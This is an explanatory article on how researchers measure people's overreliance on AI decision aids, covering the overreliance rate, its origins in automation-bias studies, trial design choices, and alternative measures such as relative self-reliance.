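# Measuring overreliance on AI decision aids: how often people accept wrong AI predictions

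## What counts as overreliance, and where the definition comes from

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers study it mostly in experiments with decision aids, which are AI systems that offer a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor or a loan officer. The experimenters know the right answer to every question, arrange for the aid to be wrong on some of them, and count how often people accept its wrong answers. Most current work uses the counting method of a few experiments from 2021 to 2023, several of which used a simulated AI.

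Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a swap. Suppose the plate holds rice, salmon and broccoli. On a trial where the researchers have planted an error, the AI fails to recognise the rice and suggests replacing the broccoli, which is already low in carbohydrates. If the participant picks the broccoli from the menu even though the rice is plainly visible, the trial counts as overreliance.

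A trial in which the AI's prediction is incorrect is a wrong-AI trial, and the overreliance rate is a simple fraction of such trials:

overreliance rate = wrong predictions accepted ÷ wrong predictions shown

A prediction counts as "accepted" when the person's final answer matches the AI's. Someone who accepts six of ten wrong predictions has an overreliance rate of 60%. The rate excludes trials on which the AI was right, because overall agreement doesn't show how often a person accepts wrong predictions. For example, if an aid is right on 80 questions out of 100, one person might agree with it on exactly those 80, while another agrees with 60 of the correct predictions and all 20 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the aid 80% of the time, but the first has an overreliance rate of zero and the second a rate of 100%.

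A person can accept or reject a prediction, and the prediction can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) labels them as follows.

| | Person accepts the prediction | Person rejects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

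The underreliance rate is the share of trials with a correct AI prediction in which the person's final answer differs from that prediction. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, as in Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024).

The table fits a yes-or-no task exactly. With more than two possible answers, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and then give a different wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues counted these cases separately, as human error. When participants saw the suggestion and its explanation straight away, they followed the wrong suggestion about which ingredient to remove on roughly 64% of wrong-AI trials, chose another wrong ingredient on 27%, and found the right one on only 8%. Subtracting the overreliance rate from 100% therefore doesn't give the share of AI errors that people corrected. Vasconcelos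 and colleagues are a little loose on this point. They describe overreliance in one place as agreeing with a wrong AI and in another as failing to correct it, but a person who replaces the AI's wrong answer with another wrong one meets only the second description.

The overreliance rate matters because human oversight of AI depends on people catching its errors. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, observe that calls for oversight make users "the last line of defense against AI failures". In a task with two possible answers, the share of final decisions that are wrong equals the aid's error rate times the overreliance rate, plus the aid's accuracy times the underreliance rate. If an aid errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer accepts 60% of its errors and overturns 2% of its correct predictions, the final error rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95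 × 0.02 = 0.049, or 4.9%, only slightly below the aid's own 5%. Professional experience reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that the readers believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so these percentages do not transfer directly to a clinic. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, presents three case studies and concludes that a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent all accidents or errors.

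### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

People often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. Most researchers now use the distinction from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person observably does, which in these experiments means following the AI's prediction.

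Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain that they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

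Experiments therefore measure trust and overreliance differently. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate how far they trusted the AI's suggestions on a five-point scale, and calculated overreliance from the ingredients they chose. Older work uses the terms less consistently. For Lee and See, "overtrust" is an attitude: trust that exceeds what the system can do. Buçinca and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, explain the same word as relying on the AI when it is wrong, which is a behaviour.

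### From misuse of automation to acceptance of wrong advice

The concept of overreliance predates the AI experiments. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named several ways the use of automation in general goes wrong. They called overreliance *misuse*, and said it could lead people to stop monitoring a machine properly or could bias their decisions. *Disuse* was the neglect or underuse of automation, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. *Abuse* was the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for its effect on human performance. The current concepts of overreliance and underreliance come directly from misuse and disuse.

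The cases behind these words involve people supervising a continuous process, rather than accepting or rejecting a single prediction about a plate of food. Lee and See mention the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also mention the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree and that they treat it as on-or-off to keep the discussion manageable, a simplification that later AI experiments built into their tasks.

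Researchers moved from studying how people supervise machines to counting people's errors when they began to study automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguished two errors that result. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it.

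Her first experiment measured both. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) covered it as a recent study, so it dates from shortly before 2000. Eighty students flew simulated flights, responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. These participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

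On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, which would now be called an overreliance rate of about 65%. The study predates the meal task by more than twenty years. Only one participant followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students who watched the gauges without it. The aid was still useful overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who didn't.

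On average, participants estimated that the aid's directives were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. They followed most of its wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy, so too high an opinion of the aid is a poor explanation for their behavior.

### The errors that the rate leaves out

The overreliance rate is in effect a rate of commission errors, because it covers only cases where the aid made a wrong prediction that a person could accept. If an aid gives no output when it should have raised an alarm, there is no prediction to include in the denominator, and the rate does not count the miss that follows.

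*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 medical students, who prescribed medicines for hypothetical patients in a simulated system that could issue alerts. Every scenario contained one genuine prescribing error. In some scenarios, the system was set up to miss that error and raise a false alert about a safe medicine. Students followed the false alert and left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of these scenarios. They missed the unflagged error in 77.8% of them, compared with 49.1% when they had no alerts. An acceptance rate would include only the first of these figures, although a dangerous prescription that gets through may well do more harm than a safe one left out. The omission figure needs to be compared with the no-alert figure because students missed the error in about half of the scenarios even without the aid.

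How much this gap matters depends on how an aid presents its results. If a system prints "no abnormality found" on every scan it judges clean, each message is a prediction, and a person who accepts a wrong one adds to the overreliance rate. If a system only alerts people when it detects something, the measure doesn't count its misses. Experiments that show a prediction on every trial avoid this problem, so their results are of little use for understanding alarm systems.

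Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who worked on alerting systems in health care, argued that the term "over-reliance" suggests a mistaken account of why people err. If the problem is that users rely too heavily on a machine, more training or stricter procedures seem like the solution, but they argued that these remedies do not address all the causes. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that supports this criticism. In some earlier studies, people made commission errors even after looking at all the information they needed to see that the automation was wrong. The overreliance rate measures how often people accept wrong answers, but not whether they skipped the check or made it and failed to catch the error.

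### How the definition settled

The idea of overreliance as an error came from automation research, but many AI experiments took the order of events in a trial from research on how people use advice from other people. In a judge-advisor experiment, a "judge" answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final one. The two-stage protocol replaces the advisor with an AI, so the person answers alone, sees the prediction, and may then revise. In the one-stage protocol, the person sees the prediction before giving any answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a sequential procedure of the two-stage kind, while four used the one-stage kind (some papers report more than one study). The first answer in a two-stage trial shows whether the AI changed the person's mind, but it isn't part of the overreliance rate.

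In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues measured overreliance as the "percentage of agreement with the AI when the AI made incorrect predictions", a form that others then adopted. A year later, Passi and Vorvoreanu similarly wrote that overreliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. In their 2023 study of when explanations help, Vasconcelos and colleagues defined overreliance as the frequency with which people agree with an incorrect AI, citing the 2021 paper.

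Buçinca and colleagues describe overreliance in their introduction as people following wrong suggestions when they "would have made a better choice on their own", but their measure does not test whether this is true. A participant who picks the broccoli when the AI suggests it counts as overreliant even if they would have picked it without help. Leaving the condition out makes the formula simpler, but it mixes people whom the AI misled with people who would have been wrong anyway.

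The definition is common today but not universal. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report overreliance as a metric, eight report underreliance, and nine or ten use newer measures that depend on the person's first answer. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) warned that researchers might face inconsistent definitions and measures.

### A broader definition for language models

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader definition for the chatbot era: relying on large language models beyond their warranted capabilities. This includes accepting incorrect outputs. One of the paper's examples is the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had made up. It also includes handing over a decision that the person should not have delegated at all.

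With this addition, someone who lets a chatbot settle a moral question or a career choice may be relying on it too much even if the advice turns out well. Often there is no answer key that could show the advice was wrong. Under the narrow definition, such a case is either appropriate reliance or impossible to score. Ibrahim and colleagues still treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own judgement and learning.

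Their paper also contains a further criterion. To find cases of overreliance among 1,339 reported AI incidents, they had three language models look for people who relied on an AI system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This criterion concerns how the person went about the decision. A radiologist who checks a wrong suggestion with care and is still taken in by it would pass, though the overreliance rate counts her acceptance as a failure. A colleague who approves a correct suggestion without looking would fail, though on the rate he scores perfectly. (Whether an acceptance can be reasonable and still count against the person is a dispute of its own.)

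The narrow definition is much easier to use in experiments because it requires only an answer key and a record of final decisions. Applying the broader definition requires first deciding what a given system is good enough to be trusted with, and people who disagree about that will disagree about how much overreliance there is.

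## Designing trials in which the AI is sometimes wrong

To measure overreliance, a researcher has to decide how often the AI will err, how many answers people can choose from, when they see the prediction, and what the errors look like. These decisions affect the overreliance rate even when people's willingness to follow the AI stays the same.

### How often the AI errs

The number of trials in which the AI is wrong equals the number of questions times the aid's error rate. An aid that is right 80% of the time makes ten wrong predictions in 50 questions. At 95% accuracy, it would take 200 questions to get ten wrong predictions, which is a lot for one volunteer to answer. This is one reason aids in experiments are often wrong on a fifth or a quarter of the questions.

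Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to pick the true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which was wrong on six of 30 mazes. With only six such trials, one person's rate of accepting wrong predictions can take just seven values, 16.7 percentage points apart. The rate is also noisy, since someone who accepts wrong predictions half the time in the long run has a better than one-in-five chance of accepting at most one or at least five of the six. Averaging over many participants reduces this noise, but six trials are still too few to reliably label a single person "overreliant".

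The number of wrong-AI trials in each condition determines how precisely a study can measure one participant's overreliance. In the meal experiment of Buçinca and colleagues, the AI was wrong on six of the 24 questions that entered the analysis. Each participant used two interfaces, with three wrong-AI trials on each, so a person's rate could change only in steps of 33.3 percentage points. Vasconcelos and colleagues halved the number of mazes for people who worked on the hardest ones. When they later compared a low bonus with a high one on hard mazes, they added a wrong-AI trial to make the number even, which gave two at each bonus level. A participant's rate at either level could only be 0, 50 or 100%. With so few trials per person, the precision of a study's results depends almost entirely on the number of participants.

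The AI's accuracy relative to its users' also matters. If the AI is far more accurate, people can score well by copying it, so a good score doesn't show whether they evaluated its advice. Many researchers therefore make the AI about as accurate as the people using it. The experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with more than 1,500 participants, used questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that this keeps the AI from being obviously better. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that equal accuracy gives people no extra incentive to rely too much or too little. They set their AI's accuracy at 80% because people had scored 83.5% in pilot studies.

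The meal experiment did not match the AI's accuracy to that of participants without AI, who found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates on 42% of the questions, while the simulated AI was right on 75%. Participants with AI help reached 56 or 57%, so they would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. The experiment still shows how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but it counted this higher-scoring strategy as overreliance.

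Even in a matched design, the AI and the participants are usually equally accurate only on average. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept an easy maze only if all of the pilot workers had solved it unaided, so the AI was probably less accurate than the participants on easy mazes. People who saw predictions without explanations overrelied on the AI less in easy mazes than in medium ones. The researchers attribute this to easy mazes taking less effort to check, but part of the difference may come from the AI's lower accuracy relative to the participants.

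### How many answers people can choose from

A person who guesses will sometimes match the AI's wrong answer by chance. With two equally attractive options this happens half the time, and with four, a quarter of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits to reduce these chance matches.

A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose people accept a share *p* of wrong predictions because the AI made them, and guess among *k* options the rest of the time. Then:

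measured rate = *p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ *k*

The table shows the rate for two values of *p*, as if a new interface had halved true acceptance from 30% to 15%.

| Options | Agreement by guessing | Rate when *p* is 30% | Rate when *p* is 15% | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 57.5% | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 25% | 47.5% | 36.3% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 23.5% | 13.5 points |

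With two options, guessing inflates the rate, and only half of the true 15-point improvement shows up in the results. Most of it shows up with ten options, which is roughly the number in each menu of the meal task.

A group that answers the same questions without AI is often a better baseline than chance, because people who know something about a task don't guess. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations on samples with 60% dark cells. Participants without the AI misclassified 4% of those samples. Participants with the AI misclassified 32% if they had been told about possible errors and 35% if they had not. Comparing these results with the 50% error rate expected from guessing would greatly understate the harm the AI did.

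Two-option tasks remain common, partly because they are simple and many real decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, have two outcomes. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 14 included a two-option decision and ten included a choice among several classes; some included both. Two options also simplify scoring. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that people can be correct in such a task only by accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice, so the accuracy of final decisions equals the share of appropriate reliance.

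When a task has more than two possible answers, the researcher has to choose which wrong answer the AI gives. People will accept a nearly right answer more often than an absurd one, so this choice affects the overreliance rate. Buçinca and colleagues made the error easy to spot by choosing meals in which only one ingredient was high in carbohydrates.

### Whether people answer before they see the prediction

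The one-stage protocol resembles many products in showing the AI's prediction straight away, but researchers using it can't distinguish people whom the AI misled from people who would have been wrong anyway. The two-stage protocol allows this distinction because people give an answer before they see the prediction, which also lets researchers calculate measures such as the switch rate. This helps explain why 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments used two or more stages.

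Asking people to answer before they see the AI's prediction may change how they think. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier findings that when the AI goes first, people decide faster and feel more confident but are more prone to anchoring, or staying too close to the first suggestion they see. Buçinca and colleagues used a required first answer as one of their interventions against overreliance. A researcher who adopts the two-stage protocol only to measure overreliance may therefore lower the rate they are trying to measure.

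Estimates differ on how much answering before seeing the AI's recommendation lowers the overreliance rate. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through written rules. In the first experiment, with 159 participants, the average overreliance rate without time pressure was 51% when people saw the recommendation first and 37% when they answered first. The researchers did not report this gap as statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 316 participants, they found no significant difference between the two orders without time pressure. With timers on the screen, people who saw the recommendation first overrelied significantly more.

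The extra step may also take time. In the first alien experiment, without time pressure, people took 65 seconds per question when they answered first and 48 seconds when they didn't. However, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Lungren and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders in radiology and found that requiring a provisional decision did not lengthen the task.

A one-stage experiment can use a separate no-AI group to estimate how often people would have answered correctly on their own. Buçinca and colleagues gave such a group the same questions on which other participants saw wrong suggestions. The no-AI group picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 8% for participants who saw the wrong suggestion straight away. The suggestions must therefore have caused many participants to answer incorrectly, although the comparison can't identify which participants.

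A no-AI group is useful in two-stage experiments too. People who know advice is coming may put little thought into their first answer. If so, their first answers will be less accurate than the no-AI group's, and their switching to the AI's answer may be weak evidence of what they really believed.

### Where the errors come from

Seven of the 22 reviewed experiments simulated the AI. Buçinca and colleagues explain that they did so to control the type and frequency of its errors. Simulation also lets researchers spread errors evenly. Vasconcelos and colleagues divided their wrong-AI trials about equally among mazes with long, medium and short solutions, so that participants would not notice a pattern. In conditions that displayed the AI's route, the path shown with a wrong prediction always ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

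Real systems seldom make errors that are so tidy or so easy to verify. If a model errs mostly on hard cases, people may find those cases hard too, and a high overreliance rate could reflect the difficulty of the questions more than deference to the AI. Researchers can address this by comparing people with and without help on the same items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports such a comparison for 122 items on which a real model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Compared with working unaided, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but people did no worse with assistance than without it on the items the model got wrong, so the result shows that the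 assistance failed to help on those items, not that it misled people.

Researchers can also make an AI's errors systematic. The cell-classification AI always failed on the same kind of sample. This resembles how a biased model might fail, but participants can learn the pattern, and the overreliance rate then partly measures how quickly they learn it.

Researchers also need to define an error carefully. Swaroop and colleagues had their AI recommend the best medicine about 60% of the time, a workable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. They counted accepting either of the last two as overreliance, so their rates include people who checked the second-best medicine, saw that it would work and looked no further.

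A researcher can use real errors and still keep some of the control of a simulation by selecting which of a trained model's predictions to show. But the mix of right and wrong predictions then no longer matches what a user of the model would encounter.

### Practice, feedback and pay

Without practice, early trials mostly show people learning the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that pilot participants behaved erratically until they were familiar with the AI, so they added two rounds of training. In the easy and medium conditions, people solved four mazes alone and then ten with the AI, which was wrong on two. The researchers told them after each training maze whether their answer was correct, but gave no feedback in the main trials, to keep people's opinion of the AI from shifting.

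Feedback during the main trials makes sense if people would get it in the job under study. But the overreliance rate will then depend on what each person has learned so far, and an early run of AI mistakes may affect all later trials.

Participants also need to know that they are free to disagree with the AI. Otherwise, they may accept wrong advice because they think they have to. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, participants answered a quiz question before the main tasks about whether they could change their prediction after seeing the advice.

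Researchers often remove people who don't engage with the task, and this can change the rate too. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of 260 participants for choosing, in more than 55% of the questions, to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. In the first alien experiment, 44 of 207 people failed the practice questions and did not continue. Both exclusions are sensible, but the resulting rates apply only to people who were able and willing to do the task.

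Pay affects how much effort participants put in. Those paid a flat fee can earn it fastest by accepting every prediction. Many studies add a bonus for accuracy, and *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reports that 47 of 88 studies combined base pay with a bonus. Such a bonus doesn't necessarily reward independent thought. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that participants usually earn it for a correct final answer, whether they solved the problem or followed the AI. When the AI is as accurate as they are, they earn about as much by copying it as by solving the problem themselves.

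The size of the bonus still matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved, and overreliance was lower at the higher rate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy led participants to seek the advice less and answer more accurately, but they remained much less willing to suspend judgement than people without AI.

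### Where the errors fall, and how long the series runs

If the AI errs on its first few questions, people may distrust it from then on. To prevent this, Swaroop and colleagues always made the first two recommendations the best available. Researchers usually randomise the order instead. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) drew ten different sequences of 30 problems for each task setting and assigned participants to them at random, so that no single arrangement of errors determined the result.

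Randomisation doesn't prevent people from changing as the series goes on. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether long experiments create some of the overreliance they report. Earlier studies often used 20 to 50 tasks, and the researchers suspected that tired participants might stop checking.

In one study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five. A statistical model supplied predictions, ten of which were wrong. The researchers divided the tasks into ten blocks of five and shuffled the order. Each block had exactly one wrong prediction, so they could calculate an overreliance rate for every block. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others took a break of at least an hour between blocks. In both groups, only some participants saw explanations of the predictions.

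Overreliance rose by about 1.5 points per block in three of the four groups, or roughly 13 points from the first block to the last. People also sped up. The fitted time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10 over the single session. These trends are consistent with fatigue, but people may also have come to trust the AI more.

The short sessions were meant to decide between these accounts but did not. Overall rates did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Among people who worked in short sessions, overreliance rose for those who saw explanations and fell slightly for those who didn't, but with about a dozen people per group, this could easily be noise. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short format may not have been less tiring. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later paper from the same line of research, says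 that overreliance increased even when people had only short, spread-out interactions, but in the original data that was true only of those who saw explanations.

Long series of tasks may add to overreliance, but in this experiment most of it was there from the start. The fitted rate in the single session was already above 45% in the first block. On the same trend, stopping after 20 tasks instead of 50 would lower the reported rate by only about four points.

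### What this means for professionals

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. The average study had about 309 participants, and it would be hard to recruit that many specialists, such as cardiologists. In half of the studies, the researchers acknowledged the limits of using laypeople for tasks outside their expertise.

The rates from these experiments are therefore poor forecasts for professionals, and could be too high or too low. A specialist can spot errors that a novice would miss, but may get out of the habit of checking an aid that is right 98% of the time. Many professionals also work under time pressure, which significantly raised overreliance in the second alien experiment when people saw the recommendation first. If their software shows its suggestion immediately, two-stage experiments may underestimate their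 overreliance.

Skilled people can also rely on AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams answered questions with AI help. They adopted wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right, and failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. These figures depend on the teams' first answers, so they are not comparable with ordinary overreliance rates. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI, as one strong team relied on it too little and one weak team relied on it too much. Anyone who needs a figure for a particular profession should measure it with members of that profession, on the kind of cases they handle.

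### A workable design

The following design suits a laboratory study in which every question has a known answer.

1. Test the questions on people without AI, and select a set that they answer correctly about 75% of the time. Give each question at least four plausible options.
2. Use 40 questions and make the AI wrong on ten. Its accuracy then matches people's own, and one person's rate moves in steps of ten points. Keep each participant in a single condition so that all ten trials count towards the same rate.
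3. Take the wrong predictions from a real model where possible. Otherwise, imitate the errors that such a model makes, and include both easy and hard questions.
4. Place one wrong prediction at random in each block of four questions, but keep the first two predictions of the series correct. Shuffle the questions for each participant.
5. Ask for a first answer if the aim is to learn when the AI changes people's minds. To test a product that shows its suggestion immediately, do the same in the experiment. In both cases, have a separate group answer the same questions without AI.
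6. Let people practise with feedback, include some wrong predictions, and check that they know they can reject the AI's answer. Give no feedback in the main trials unless the real job provides it.
7. Pay a bonus for each correct final answer, large enough to make checking worthwhile.
8. Report the number of wrong-AI trials per person, the number of options, the pay and any exclusions. Give the overreliance rate for each block as well as overall, and show how often the no-AI group chose the same wrong answers.

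## Calculating the rate, and why the same data can give different figures

Two researchers can report different levels of overreliance from the same answers because the term can refer to several different fractions. Fictitious data from a two-stage experiment show how. The experiment has 1,000 trials, and the AI is wrong in 200 of them. In each trial, a person chooses one of several possible answers, sees the AI's prediction, and then either keeps their first answer or adopts the AI's.

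| AI's prediction | Person's first answer | Trials | Switch to the AI's answer | Keep the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong | The AI's wrong answer | 30 | – | 30 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Right | Right | 560 | – | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 240 | 168 | 72 |

Researchers have used the word "overreliance" for each of the following fractions.

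| What counts as overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer is the AI's wrong answer | (30 + 30 + 30) ÷ 200 | 45% |
| The person first disagrees, then switches to the AI's wrong answer | (30 + 30) ÷ (120 + 50) | 35% |
| The person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 30 ÷ 120 | 25% |

The standard overreliance rate for these 200 trials is 45%. On 30 of them, people had chosen the same wrong answer as the AI before they saw its answer, so coincidental agreement accounts for 15 of the 45 percentage points.

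The 35% leaves out those coincidences. *Adjust for Trust*, in which laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, considers only trials on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. It defines overreliance as switching to the AI's answer when that answer is wrong, which is the switch rate for wrong-AI trials. This figure still includes 30 trials on which the AI influenced people who were already wrong, so they switched from one wrong answer to another.

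The 25% covers only cases in which the AI led someone to give up a right answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They use "over-reliance" only for cases in which a person starts out right and changes their answer because of wrong advice. This definition leaves out 80 of the 200 trials in which the AI was wrong, because the person's first answer was also wrong.

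If a question has only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right, so the 35% and 25% calculations would use the same trials and give the same result. The science questions in *Adjust for Trust* had two options and the diagnoses had four, so the choice of definition could affect only the doctors' figures.

All three calculations are legitimate, but comparing their results across papers can mislead. Someone who reads 45% in one paper and 25% in another might conclude that the second paper's interface is safer, even if people behaved the same way with both.

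The way rates are averaged can also change the figure. Suppose one participant gives up one of two right answers and another gives up one of eight. Their individual rates are 50% and 12.5%, which average 31%, but pooling their trials gives two out of ten, or 20%. The overreliance rate avoids this discrepancy as long as everyone sees the same number of wrong predictions. The discrepancy remains for rates that depend on the first answer, because people differ in how often they start out right. Such a rate can't be calculated for a participant whose first answer is wrong on every wrong-AI trial.

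### Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance

The 25% has a better-known counterpart. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures, one for wrong advice and one for right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people change to the right one when the AI is right. In the constructed data:

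RSR = 90 ÷ 120 = 75%

RAIR = 168 ÷ 240 = 70%

The 25% is therefore 1 minus RSR. Someone who always recognised which advice to take would score 100% on both measures.

The underreliance rate is 72 ÷ 800, or 9%. It is low partly because people had already found the right answer on 560 of the 800 trials with a correct prediction, and they kept that answer every time. Performance looks worse under RAIR, which covers only the other 240 trials, where people needed the AI's help and rejected it 30% of the time. *Adjust for Trust* uses this second calculation and calls the result under-reliance, so neither that term nor "overreliance" reliably indicates which denominator was used.

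RSR and RAIR also show how advice changes accuracy. People's first answers are right on 680 of the 1,000 trials, an accuracy of 68%, while the AI's accuracy is 80%. On 240 trials the person is wrong at first and the AI is right. On 120 it is the other way round. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call such cases "exploitable" and "dangerous" respectively. People gain 70% of the exploitable cases and lose 25% of the dangerous ones:

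final accuracy = 68% + (0.70 × 24%) − (0.25 × 12%) = 81.8%

The formula is exact here because nobody abandons a right answer that matches the AI's, and nobody finds the right answer after they and the AI were both wrong. In real data, a few people will do each.

The accuracy of 81.8% is higher than both the people's 68% and the AI's 80%, which makes this a case of complementary performance. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when this condition holds. The constructed participants meet it by just 1.8 percentage points. They would have reached 92% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

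### The case for leaving out coincidental agreement

Schemmer and colleagues objected to measures based only on final answers because these don't show why a person agrees with the AI. As Raees and Papangelis summarise the objection, the person may have judged the advice correctly, or their own answer may have happened to match it.

Von Felten and colleagues apply this reasoning to individual trials. They argue that a trial isn't evidence of reliance if the person's first answer matches the AI's, because the person may have gone on trusting their own judgement. RSR and RAIR therefore use only trials on which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

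In the constructed data, people first gave a wrong answer different from the AI's on 50 trials. Suppose the questions had instead misled people and the AI in the same way, so that people started with the AI's wrong answer on all 50 and kept it. The overreliance rate would rise from 45% to 110 ÷ 200, or 55%. RSR would remain at 75%, because people who started with right answers would keep them just as often as before. The higher overreliance rate would not be a sign of greater deference to the AI.

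### Why shared errors still matter

The reply to this argument is that shared errors also do harm. The wrong medicine is just as bad for a patient if the doctor had already chosen it before seeing the AI's advice. In the constructed data, 110 final answers on wrong-AI trials are wrong, and 1 minus RSR accounts for only 30 of them. Even participants who scored 100% on both RSR and RAIR would give 80 wrong answers if they always chose either their own answer or the AI's. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors needs to know how many errors get through, and the overreliance rate comes much closer to measuring this than RSR does.

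The AI may also affect someone's decision when it agrees with them. Suppose a loan officer is inclined to approve an application that she should reject. She is unsure and considers phoning the applicant's employer, but the AI also recommends approval, so she doesn't call. A two-stage experiment would record that she gave the same answer twice, so RSR would leave her out, although the AI's agreement may be the reason she never discovered her mistake.

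Kong and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this effect. A person and an AI often draw on some of the same evidence, such as a standard textbook method. If the person treats the AI's recommendation as independent, they count the shared evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares it to an echo chamber, because an AI that repeats someone's own thinking strengthens their belief without adding evidence.

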